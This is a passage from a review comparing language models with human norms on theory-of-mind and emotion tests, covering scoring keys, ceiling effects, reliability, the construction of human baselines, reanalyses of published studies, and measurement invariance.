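The controls' scores spread out without becoming more reliable because, by a rough estimate, slightly more than half of the extra variance was noise. Multiplying the variance by the retest correlation estimates how much of it reflects lasting differences. That part rose from 2.4 to 3.5, while the part due to chance rose from 1.7 to 2.8. A plausible reason for the added noise is that people lose points under the strict key if they understand the hint but don't spell it out. Examiners did not ask for more detail, so the same person might mention John at one visit and leave him out at the next.

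Under the strict key, patients' scores correlated more strongly with a test of practical skills (0.38, up from 0.28), although the improvement was no longer significant after controlling for general cognitive ability. The gap between patients and controls was almost the same under both keys (0.79 standard deviations under the original and 0.77 under the strict one), so the original key's ceiling had not made it worse at separating these groups.

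Results differed slightly in a smaller sample of 38 people with early psychosis and 39 controls. The strict key reduced perfect scores from 5 to 1 among the patients and from 9 to 4 among the controls, and only this key still separated the groups significantly at the second visit. Internal consistency among the controls at the first visit rose from a very low level but remained inadequate. More than half of the people in both groups still scored 17 or higher. Detecting milder impairments may require a test with a higher ceiling. The paper nevertheless recommends the strict key, and suggests writing new stories or awarding more than two points per item.

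Comparing a model with people on this test requires scoring both with the same key. A score of 18 is average under the original key's norms but 0.8 standard deviations above average under the strict key's. A team that scored a model with the more lenient original key but used the strict key's norms would make an average performance look good. The strict key also favours long, explicit answers, which could give a wordy model an advantage unrelated to social understanding.

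### Harder tests for adults

Test makers can also make the material harder, often by using film. Viewers have to follow facial expressions and tone of voice at the speed of a conversation, whereas readers of a written story can take their time.

The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition shows four people at a dinner party. As *Transfer effects of animal-assisted therapy on socioemotional skills in adult inpatient rehabilitation* describes the German version, the 15-minute film stops 43 times for questions, mostly about what the characters think, feel or intend. It is one of the eight tests that Yeung and colleagues found most often in studies of healthy adults, and one of the five without a ceiling effect. (The hinting task is another of the five, even though SCOPE's controls averaged 90% under the original key. The review averages over studies that scored the task in different ways.)

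The film test also seems reliable. Ogata, Hori and colleagues, in *Development and Initial Validation of the Japanese Version of the Movie*, report acceptable internal consistency and excellent retest reliability. The main drawback is that the test takes about 45 minutes, compared with seven for the hinting task. Dubbing may also affect the results. Murray, Johnston and colleagues (2017) write in *A new test of advanced theory of mind* that a Spanish version did worse than the Eyes Test.

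Murray's team made a much shorter test, the Strange Stories Film Task, which has 12 social clips and three control clips and runs a little over six minutes. In one clip, Alice plays a song on her guitar, badly and out of tune, and Max tells her it sounds really good. Viewers explain why he said so. They get two points for saying he didn't want to hurt her feelings, one for saying he is nice, and none for saying he liked the song. They also suggest what Alice might say next. Asking Max whether he really means it earns two points, and a simple "thank you" earns one.

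The researchers gave this test and a short written version of the Strange Stories to 20 autistic adults and 20 controls. The table shows how far a perfect score lies above the controls' average on each test, with the hinting task for comparison.

| Test | Controls' average | Perfect score, in standard deviations above average | Internal consistency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting task, original key | 17.9 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.53 | *Measuring mentalizing* |
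| Hinting task, strict key | 16.0 of 20 | 1.6 | 0.55 | *Measuring mentalizing* |
| Strange Stories, written | 13.4 of 16 | 1.5 | not reported | Murray and colleagues |
| Film task, explaining the remark | 18.8 of 24 | 2.2 | 0.58 | Murray and colleagues |
| Film task, what to say next | 17.0 of 24 | 1.7 | 0.73 | Murray and colleagues |

Scores on the film task bunch less near the maximum than scores on the written stories, but its main score isn't much more consistent than the hinting task's. With only 20 controls, these figures are rough. The question about what to say next looks more promising than the one about explaining the remark. It was more consistent and separated autistic people from controls more clearly, with a gap of 1.52 standard deviations compared with 1.00.

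Video tests aren't necessarily harder, and a test without a ceiling effect can still be unreliable. Healthy adults averaged 87% on another video test, the Adult Theory of Mind test, in the studies that Yeung and colleagues reviewed. Morrison and colleagues found no ceiling effect on the hinting task, but its internal consistency was 0.40 among their controls and 0.74 among autistic adults.

### Response times and better-placed items

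Response times can separate people who all give the right answer. Trognon and colleagues include them in their norms, partly because earlier research suggests that some autistic people reach nearly normal accuracy through slower, more effortful processing. But speed is hard to interpret. In their data, people in their fifties took longer than people over 60, which would be surprising if slowness simply meant declining ability. People may also answer slowly because they are careful. A model's response time depends on the hardware and the length of its output, so we would learn nothing about social cognition by comparing it with human response times.

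A better solution for comparisons with models is to choose items that distinguish able test takers from one another. Suppose one person's odds of passing any item are twice another's. If the weaker person passes each item 97% of the time, the stronger one passes 98.5% of the time, and their scores on ten such items differ by only 0.15 points on average. If the weaker person passes each item half the time, the stronger one passes two thirds of the time, and the average difference over ten items is 1.7 points. Scores on the harder items also vary more by chance, but even after accounting for this, about 120 of the easy items would be needed to separate the two people as well as ten of the hard ones do.

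Items that half of adults pass are best for separating people near the average. To distinguish the best test takers from good ones, a test needs items that most adults fail. Test makers can find these items with the help of item response models, which estimate item difficulty and test takers' ability on the same scale. The Birmingham test of true stories already has some, with pass rates as low as 16%.

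It is hard to tell whether people fail an item because it requires unusual insight or because it is unclear. When Murray's team piloted its film clips, it dropped those that fewer than a quarter of viewers fully understood. This was a reasonable precaution against bad clips, but it may also have removed the best items for testing very able people.

### What makes a hard item hard?

Making an item harder may also add demands on memory or reading. *Using Fiction to Assess Mental State Understanding* introduced the Short Story Task to detect subtle differences between adults. The task requires people to read and interpret a Hemingway story, so their scores could depend on literary comprehension or practice with fiction.

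Researchers often use control questions to check for such problems, but these can have ceilings too. In the study by Murray and colleagues, control participants averaged 11.85 out of 12 on simple memory questions about the social clips, such as which instrument Alice was playing. Questions this easy can reveal serious lapses but not ordinary differences in memory. The three control clips were more useful, because they required reasoning about things like money or natural events rather than minds. Both groups found these clips fairly hard and scored about equally on explaining them. Three clips are too few to settle the matter, but this result suggests that the autistic participants' lower scores on the social clips were not just due to trouble with reasoning or following a film.

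Researchers can also remove the memory load and see whether the differences remain. *What Was His Name, Again?* describes experiments by Maylor and colleagues, who gave the Strange Stories to groups with average ages of 19, 67 and 81. Scores fell with age, and older adults still did worse when they didn't have to remember the details of the story. Memory therefore can't fully explain the decline, though other demands, such as reading, might contribute.

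*Mindreading quality versus quantity* notes that tests complex enough to separate adults often fail to correlate with each other. Across all the measures that Yeung and colleagues reviewed, only 63 of 93 correlations between tests were above 0.19, even though they used the highest figure when a study reported several for the same pair. Noise explains only part of such disagreement, so each test is probably difficult partly for reasons specific to that test.

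The same uncertainty applies to harder tests written for models. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) built *CogToM*, a test with more than 8,000 questions in two languages covering 46 kinds of task, and found large differences among 22 models, including GPT-5.1. The test is hard enough to separate those models, but that doesn't show it can separate people. The team had 49 people validate the questions, but a norm would require a much larger sample to take the test under the same conditions as the models. Some questions that models fail may be ones that nearly every adult gets right. Those questions would reveal a model's weaknesses but couldn't show that it was better than people.

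## How have language models scored against people?

Language models seem to have overtaken the average person on many written tests of social cognition between about 2022 and 2025. A GPT-3 model scored below people on most tasks in one battery, GPT-4 matched or beat people on four of five tests in 2023, and six models tested around the start of 2025 beat the human average by a wide margin on five tests of emotional intelligence. Models released in 2026 have mostly been tested on harder or more interactive tasks, and people still lead on most of those. Researchers also defined the human score differently, some as the average of about 50 volunteers and others as a majority vote or the score of the single best participant.

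### GPT-4's advantage of zero

Strachan's team gave models the false belief task, the hinting task, the Strange Stories, the faux pas test and a test of irony. In the irony test, a character makes a sincere or ironic remark and the test taker says whether the character believed it. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and LLaMA2-70B from Meta, all tested in 2023 and long since superseded. Both people and models did almost perfectly on the false belief task, so the team ran no statistical test on it. On the other four tests, the team reports the following gaps between models and people. A positive figure means the model did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

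| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (12 stories) | 0.00* | −0.17* | −0.42* |
| Hinting task (10 stories) | 0.00* | 0.00 | −0.20* |
| Strange Stories (8 stories, 16 points) | 0.13* | −0.06 | −0.13* |
| Faux pas (10 stories) | −0.40* | −0.80* | 0.10* |

GPT-4 was "significantly better" than people on irony and hinting, with a reported difference of 0.00 on each. These figures can't be test statistics (measures of how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference), even though the paper labels them $Z$, which normally means a test statistic. The team calculated its effect size, $r$, by dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of cases. On the irony test, $r$ was 0.32 and there were 65 cases (15 runs and 50 people), so the test statistic must have been about $0.32 \times \sqrt{65} = 2.6$.

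The printed figures also correspond to whole numbers of stories or points. For example, −0.17 is two of the 12 irony stories, −0.42 is five of the 12, and 0.13 is two of the 16 points on the Strange Stories. The figures are almost certainly differences in typical score, as shares of the maximum.

The typical GPT-4 run therefore scored no higher than the typical person on irony and hinting. The result could still be statistically significant because the team used a test that compares ranks, which can detect a difference even when most scores are tied. If all 15 runs and 33 of the 50 people got full marks, and the other 17 people made one mistake each, the typical run and the typical person would be tied, but $r$ would be 0.32, the same as the published figure. The real scores may have been distributed differently, but "above human levels" here probably means that GPT-4 tied with many people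 and made fewer mistakes than the rest.

The other two differences are more substantial. GPT-4 typically scored two points out of 16 higher than people on the Strange Stories, and got four fewer faux pas stories right out of ten. (Follow-up experiments suggested that it lost those points mainly by refusing to commit to an answer, and that LLaMA2's success came from a bias towards saying that the speaker didn't know.)

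The team also wrote new stories for each published test, in case the originals were in the models' training data. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the originals.

### Averages and percentiles

In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) used six tasks and reported where a model fell among individual people on most of them. They wanted to know whether exposure to language is enough to produce human-like answers, so they chose a version of GPT-3 that had not been trained on human feedback, although stronger models were already available.

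The tasks included the Strange Stories, the Short Story Task and a false belief task in which people filled in the missing last word of a passage. In the recursive mindreading task, people followed chains of up to seven levels, such as "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw".

The other two tasks tested whether people take account of what a speaker knows. "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but probably not if the speaker knows that the heater is broken. If David has looked at all three of his pizzas and says that some have cheese in the crust, a listener can infer that not all of them do, but the listener can't infer this if David has looked at only two. The team tested this kind of inference, called a scalar implicature, in two experiments.

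| Task | People (% correct) | GPT-3 (% correct) | GPT-3's approximate percentile among people | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 83 | 74 | none (one question per person) | yes |
| Recursive mindreading | 84 | 73 | 16 | yes |
| Short Story Task | 46 | 62 | 73 | no |
| Strange Stories | 86 | 83 | 36 | no |
| Indirect requests | 63 | 50 | 11 | no |
| Scalar implicature, first experiment | 59 | 25 | 19 | yes |
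| Scalar implicature, second experiment | 73 | 45 | 12 | yes |

The result for indirect requests shows why "no significant difference from people" is a poor definition of human level. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, whether or not the speaker knew about the obstacle, so it was right exactly half the time. It scored about as low as the bottom tenth of participants, but the difference from the human average wasn't significant, probably because the task had too few passages for a precise estimate. On the Short Story Task, GPT-3 outscored nearly three quarters of people, and that difference wasn't significant either.

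GPT-3's lead on the Short Story Task also seems to reflect reading comprehension. It answered all the comprehension questions correctly, and among the 55 people who did the same, it scored at the 50th percentile on the questions about characters' minds.

The human scores depend heavily on which participants were kept. For the false belief task, Jones and colleagues started with data from 1,156 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 613. Most of the others had failed a check on where the object was at the start and end of the story. For the Strange Stories, the team dropped 16 of 44 students for doing badly on control stories. They acknowledge that such exclusions may inflate the human scores. Even so, people scored only 83% on the false belief task, whereas Strachan's volunteers were close to perfect on their version. The tasks differed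 in format, and Jones's participants could not look back at the passage when answering.

### A majority vote as the human score

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and elsewhere, has the largest human sample. The researchers wrote seven short stories about social situations such as infidelity and rivalry at work, each with 20 statements to mark as true or false. Half the statements were about facts and half about mental states. Each mental-state statement had between two and six minds or attitudes nested inside each other, and that number is the statement's "order".

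In April 2023, the survey company Qualtrics collected answers from 29,259 people in the UK aged 18 to 65 whose first language was English. Age groups and sexes were evenly represented. Each person read one story and judged one statement. The survey had no attention check, but respondents had to explain their answers, and Qualtrics removed those who wrote gibberish or appeared to have used a machine.

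Each person answered only one question, so despite the large sample, nobody has a total score, and the study can't describe how people vary or give a model a percentile. The models gave one answer per statement in each version of the test, so the researchers used a majority vote to reduce the human data to one answer as well. The four versions varied whether the story stayed on the screen and whether "true" or "false" came first, so each vote combined about 52 people's answers.

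A group's vote can be much more accurate than its individual members. If 60% of a group mark a statement correctly, the group's answer counts as fully correct. If every respondent had a 70% chance of being right on every statement, votes of 52 people would be right more than 99% of the time. The published human score of 90.4% on the mental-state statements is based on group votes, so a typical adult might score quite differently.

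GPT-4 got 88.6% on the same statements, which was not significantly different from the human vote. Flan-PaLM, an earlier Google model, got 84.3%, which was significantly lower than the vote. GPT-3.5 and LaMDA, another Google model, did no better than chance. If individuals do worse than the vote, as seems likely, GPT-4 may have done better than the average adult, but the reported scores can't show this.

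The abstract also says that GPT-4 exceeded adults on sixth-order statements, scoring 93% against the human vote's 82%, but the results section reports no significant difference. There were only 14 sixth-order statements, each counted once per version of the test, so the gap amounts to six answers out of 56. On fifth-order statements, people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, 98% to 82%.

The scores don't fall steadily as the statements get more complex. The human vote was right on 82% of fourth-order statements and 98% of fifth-order ones. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process at the fifth order. A simpler explanation is that the 14 fourth-order statements happened to be hard, which would also fit GPT-4's drop from 95% at the third order to 73% at the fourth. The researchers checked those statements for anything unusual and found nothing.

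### Tests of emotion

Models have done especially well on tests of emotion. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) tested six models in December 2024 and January 2025: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took five multiple-choice tests, ten times each.

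In two of the tests, the test taker picks the emotion somebody is likely to feel. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In the other three tests, the test taker picks what somebody should do or think, for example when nobody at a new job is friendly. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

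| Test | People (SD) | Six models | Gap in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | 52% (7) | 78% | 3.7 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | 60% (13) | 78% | 1.4 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | 67% (18) | 85% | 1.0 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulating one's own emotions | 56% (11) | 86% | 2.7 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, managing other people's emotions | 45% (18) | 75% | 1.7 |

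The human averages are all well below the maximum, so models have room to score higher. Even the smallest gap between the models and the human average would put the models at about the 84th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve.

The largest gap is the least trustworthy. The first test has 44 items, and people got about half of them right. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48/44}$, or 7.5 percentage points, if the items were equally hard, and slightly less if they weren't. The reported standard deviation is about the same size, so either the 112 Australian students hardly differed in ability, or the original researchers calculated the scores in a way that compressed them. When Schlegel's team gave an 18-item version to 90 people recruited online, the average score was 69%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The models' lead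 over a present-day sample could be much smaller than 3.7 standard deviations.

Schlegel and colleagues also compared which items were hard for people and for models. Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of model answers that were correct. Models therefore tended to do better on items that people found easier, but human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in model accuracy across items. The six models gave very similar answers.

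Results on the Eyes Test are similar. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times in February 2025 on both the original test and Kim's team's multiracial version, and compared its scores with Kim's human data. GPT-4o averaged 90% on the original, where 17,680 people averaged 71%, and 83% on the multiracial version, where 9,295 people averaged 62%. GPT-4o's scores are 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations above the human averages, or roughly the 91st and 95th percentiles if human scores follow a bell curve.

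Akben's team criticises earlier studies for comparing models only with the average person, so it compared GPT-4o's scores with people's at many points, from the lowest scorers to the highest. It concludes that GPT-4o's advantage extends even to the "expert-level" group. GPT-4o doesn't beat every expert, though, because at least one person got full marks on the original test and GPT-4o never did.

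The researchers drew random groups of 5 to 90 people and took each group's most popular answer to each item, then did the same with runs of GPT-4o. The human groups were significantly more accurate, so a model can outscore most individuals but still do worse than a group of them. People make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote, whereas runs of one model mostly repeat the same mistakes. Crowds also have an advantage on these tests because the original answer key was chosen by consensus. Mixed groups with nine people for every run of GPT-4o were the most accurate.

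By 2025, models were also doing even better against people on the Strange Stories test. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), the best models outscored human participants of various ages and cultural backgrounds on a revised version of the test, while small models such as Tiny Llama did badly.

### Games against an opponent

All these tests ask about people in stories or photographs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead had people and models play two games in which they had to anticipate an opponent. The paper came out in August 2026, but the researchers tested the models between August and October 2025, so the newest model they tested was GPT-5.

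In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns more by predicting the employer's choice. The employer is a computer program that learns from the employee's past choices and accounts for the employee learning from the program's choices.

The 67 people, who played in person in Oxford, averaged 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.533, which was not significantly different. The data are compatible with GPT-5 having anything from no deficit to one of just over half a standard deviation, so it is fair but imprecise to say that it matched people.

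Other models did much worse until the researchers changed the instructions. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds and earned 0.371, far less than people. When it was prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it earned 0.556, slightly but not significantly more than people.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The first did not reason about the player's thinking, the second did so one step deep, and the third two steps deep. To win consistently, a player has to think exactly one step further than the opponent, so more reasoning isn't always better.

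The analysis covered 172 people recruited online, each of whom played 40 rounds against every program. GPT-5 scored 1.58 standard deviations above their average and did better than they did against each of the three programs. People's scores fell slightly as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. DeepSeek's model scored lower than people did.

The conditions favoured the models, which saw a record of the last ten rounds while people had to rely on memory. People also had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors and four in the inspection game, while the models had no time limit. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would be stronger if people had the same record or the models were limited in the same way. GPT-5's lead could therefore partly reflect better access to past moves rather than a better understanding of the opponent.

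The abstract reports samples of 251 people and 2,099 "agents". Each agent is one run of one of a few models, so the team tested far fewer than 2,099 different systems.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models have mostly taken tests designed for AI systems, with a small human comparison group. The clearest result for several leading models of 2026 is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*. It reports a rerun of part of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark of questions about who knows what in conversations that people join and leave. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly counted Nathaniel among those who knew about it.

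People scored 87.5% on a strict measure that requires correct answers to every question about the same piece of information. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The best model in 2023 had scored 12.3%.

Strict scoring makes small differences in accuracy look larger. Someone who gets each of five questions right 95% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 77% of the time. The human figure also comes from graduate students who took the test for the original paper, not from a normative sample. The rerun used a language model to grade the answers, while the original paper used simpler automatic methods, so models and people may not have been scored in quite the same way. At least one official answer also looks doubtful. It concerns a conversation in which a character greets Nina by another woman's name,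 and the model gave the reasonable answer that he had confused the two.

People had a larger lead in *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether a system can complete simulated tasks while respecting social norms it has to discover through interaction. People completed the task and respected the norms 88% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so at most 55% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, although all three completed at least 83% of the tasks when norms weren't scored. A model that was told the norms reached about 90%, so the main difficulty seems to be working out the norms rather than following them.

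*SocialReasonBench* (2026) tested human evaluators and language models on videos of social situations. The human evaluators scored between about 85% and 93% on seven kinds of question. Models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did best at recognising intentions and emotions and worse on questions about causes. On questions about how events might have gone differently, people scored 88% and the best model scored 62%.

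Two other benchmarks give more mixed results. *PerSo* (2026) uses real arguments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The best human participant beat the best model at inferring beliefs, intentions and emotions, but the best model did slightly better on a task that tested behaviour. Matching the best participant is a demanding standard that gets harder to meet as more people take part.

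*FriendBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two people know each other or are strangers, and reports human results for both the average rater and the majority vote. Whether the best model or the human majority vote scored higher depended on the format, such as text or audio. Most models scored close to chance, and one recognised only 8.3% of the familiar pairs from text because it nearly always answered "stranger".

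These results are compatible with the high scores on older tests. Researchers who build a benchmark usually want one that current models haven't solved, so new benchmarks will tend to show people ahead. Still, the results suggest that a model can do well on stories and multiple-choice questions and fall short of people on longer conversations, videos or interaction.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of the newest models (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4) with a human normative sample on a test of social cognition.

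Researchers still cite the older studies as evidence of what models can do. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (October 2026) cites both Strachan's and Schlegel's results. It states that Strachan's models were compared with 1,907 people on the five tests, but only 250 people took those tests, about 50 for each. The other 1,657 answered single questions in the follow-up experiments.

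### The main comparisons side by side

For each main claim, the table lists the human sample, who was left out, and whether people scored too close to the maximum for a model to show an advantage.

| Study | Human sample | Exclusions | Ceiling among people | Claim about models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strachan and colleagues | 250 online volunteers, about 50 per test | 13 across all experiments, for off-topic or apparently AI-written answers | Yes on false belief, probably on irony and hinting | GPT-4 at or above human levels except on faux pas |
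| Jones and colleagues | Students and online workers, from 44 to 1,156 per task before exclusions | 543 of 1,156 on false belief, 16 of 44 on the Strange Stories, fewer people on other tasks | No, averages from 46% to 86% | GPT-3 matches people on some tasks and falls short on others |
| Street and colleagues | 29,259 UK adults, one statement each | Nonsensical and machine-written answers, number not given | Close to it at some orders, with votes 90% correct overall | GPT-4 at adult level, and above it at the sixth order |
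| Schlegel and colleagues | 112 to 200 people per test, from earlier validation studies | Not given for the validation samples | No, averages from 45% to 67% | Six models outperform the human average on all five tests |
| Akben and colleagues | 17,680 and 9,295 people, from Kim's data | Not given | No, averages of 71% and 62% | GPT-4o beats individuals at all skill levels but loses to groups |
| Sohail and colleagues | 67 people in person and 185 online | People who missed too many rounds, including 13 of the 185 | No sign of one | GPT-5 level with people in one game and ahead in the other |

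## Does the same score mean the same thing in a model as in a person?

Comparisons between models and people usually assume measurement invariance, that is, that equal scores reflect equal ability. Researchers don't take this for granted even when they compare two groups of people. Suppose that scores on a 20-item test follow the rule

$$\text{score} = \tau + \lambda\theta + \text{chance},$$

where $\theta$ is ability (zero for an average person), $\lambda$ is the number of points that each unit of ability adds, and $\tau$ is the expected score of someone with average ability. If $\tau$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 3 for people, a person's score of 16 points to an ability of 2. Now suppose that something in the wording of the questions helps models, so that their $\tau$ is 16. A model that scores 16 then has only average ability. The test would still rank models correctly against each other, because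 $\lambda$ is the same, but it would flatter them in any comparison with people. If $\lambda$ were zero for models, their scores would depend entirely on something else, and even the ranking would be worthless.

Researchers often check whether answers to different items correlate in the same way in models and in people. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) checked this for two personality questionnaires and found that the factor structure found in people did not appear in the answers of three language models. Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so the result may not apply to tests of theory of mind. But it does show that a model's score on a questionnaire can fail to reflect the trait that the questionnaire measures in people.

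Evidence that a test is valid for people consists mostly of correlations among people, which may not hold for models. Someone who can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics, but we wouldn't infer this about a pocket calculator. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites evidence that performance on false belief tasks correlates with real-world skills such as detecting lies and avoiding faux pas. That is a reason to expect a child who passes to be better at detecting lies, but it doesn't justify the same inference about a model.

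The same question may also pose a different problem to a model. Strachan and colleagues point out that the false belief task is challenging for people because they have to set aside what they themselves know, not because they have to remember where the boy left the object. A model without a viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside, so we would learn less from its correct answer than from a person's.

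### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about theory of mind in models largely because they mean different things by it. Some are asking about behaviour. On this view, a model has theory of mind if, given the same information about someone's action, it attributes the same mental state to that person as people do. Others are asking about computation, and want to know whether the model gets from the action to its answer by the same process that people use.

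A stricter claim is that both processes are theory-like, meaning that they represent how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use this to infer an action's likely causes. Researchers haven't settled whether people do this. People may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or learn direct links between visible cues and mental states.

To see why the computation matters, imagine a program that answers multiplication problems from a stored table. Whenever someone finds a problem the table lacks, the program's makers add it. The score keeps rising, but the program never learns to multiply. Hu's team worries that companies may be doing something similar, which it calls "training away", by updating their models on published test items that earlier versions got wrong.

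A model can give the right answer without considering what a person believes. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) applies Quesque and Rossetti's criteria to models and raises the same concern, that they may pass a test by matching its story to similar ones in their training data.

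A model can also appear to lack theory of mind because it loses track of a long text, misunderstands an unfamiliar word or reasons badly about physical objects. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem with young children, some of whom fail standard tasks but show signs of the ability when the tasks are less demanding.

### Altered stories

The best-known evidence that models were right for the wrong reasons is Ullman's (2023) *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman started with two story-based tests that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Ullman made small changes that should change the correct answer and recorded the probability GPT-3.5 gave to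 each possible next word.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
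| Both of the cat's containers are see-through | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

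Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than an average score. If a program answers 25 for 5 × 5 but fails completely at 213 × 261, it hasn't learned to multiply, however many easy problems it gets right.

GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to the story. With the transparent bag, it correctly favoured "popcorn" when the text ended by saying what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported "chocolate" for this question too, and traced the difference to an extra space in the original prompt.

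Ullman assumed that altering the stories would make no difference to anyone who has theory of mind. But the 757 people who were given altered stories by Strachan's team also failed half of the alterations. Although the models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu and colleagues note, we can't treat failure on an altered story as proof that a test taker lacks theory of mind unless we would say the same of many adults.

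One possible reason for these failures is that readers, unlike people who watch a scene, expect every detail to matter. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Hu's team gives another example from a published test, in which a hard drive containing audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files" and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, which is the wrong answer. Models may be especially prone to such mistakes because companies train them to be cooperative, which may encourage them to read meaning into irrelevant details.

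Many of the models' errors probably come from physical reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that a 2025 study resolved many of these errors by spelling out what the changes imply about the physical world. This explanation doesn't work for the question about Mark, which requires no new physical reasoning. But that story also says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which wrongly suggests that something happened.

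### What the faux pas scores measured

GPT-4 scored well below people on the faux pas test, while LLaMA2-70B scored above them. Strachan's team ran further experiments to find out why, and the results reversed the apparent ranking of the two models.

GPT-4 usually recognised that the remark about Jill's curtains was hurtful. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't say, which the scoring key counts as wrong. Only two of 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 said the speaker did know. The team considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what the speaker knew, they could come up with several possibilities but not rank them, or they could do both but were too cautious to commit to an answer.

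To decide between these, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right. This favours the third explanation, although a model could also have got full marks by always answering "didn't know".

The team therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know (the faux pas version), suggested that they did, or suggested neither (the neutral version). Each of 900 new participants answered one question, and the models answered each version 15 times. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both of the others, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one in which the speaker seemed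 to know. It also answered every time that somebody had made an inappropriate remark, even in the versions without a faux pas. GPT-4 gave that answer for 15% of neutral stories and 28% of those in which the speaker seemed to know, close to the figures for people (19% and 30%).

LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score therefore seems to reflect a bias towards saying that the speaker didn't know, though the stories did have some effect on its answers. GPT-4's low score mostly reflects caution. Some of this caution remained under the new wording, when GPT-4 said it was unsure about 47% of neutral stories, compared with 9% for people. "Unsure" is arguably the better answer for a story that gives no clue either way.

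### The effect of the word "thinks"

The false belief passages that Jones and colleagues used are better protected against such biases. They cover 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, 192 passages in total. In half of the versions, the character is away when the object moves (a false belief), and in the other half, the character sees it move (a true belief). Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence about either what the character thinks ("John thinks the book is in the...") or what the character does ("John looks for the book in the..."). The versions also vary which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last.

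In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave these passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 14 (34%) gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

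The study is also relevant to measurement invariance. If the same things make a passage hard for people and for models, their answers should vary together across passages. The most human-like model accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers, a correlation of about 0.5. This is close to what Schlegel and colleagues found on tests of emotion. The true figure for the false belief passages may be higher, because only about three people read each version, which makes the human data noisy.

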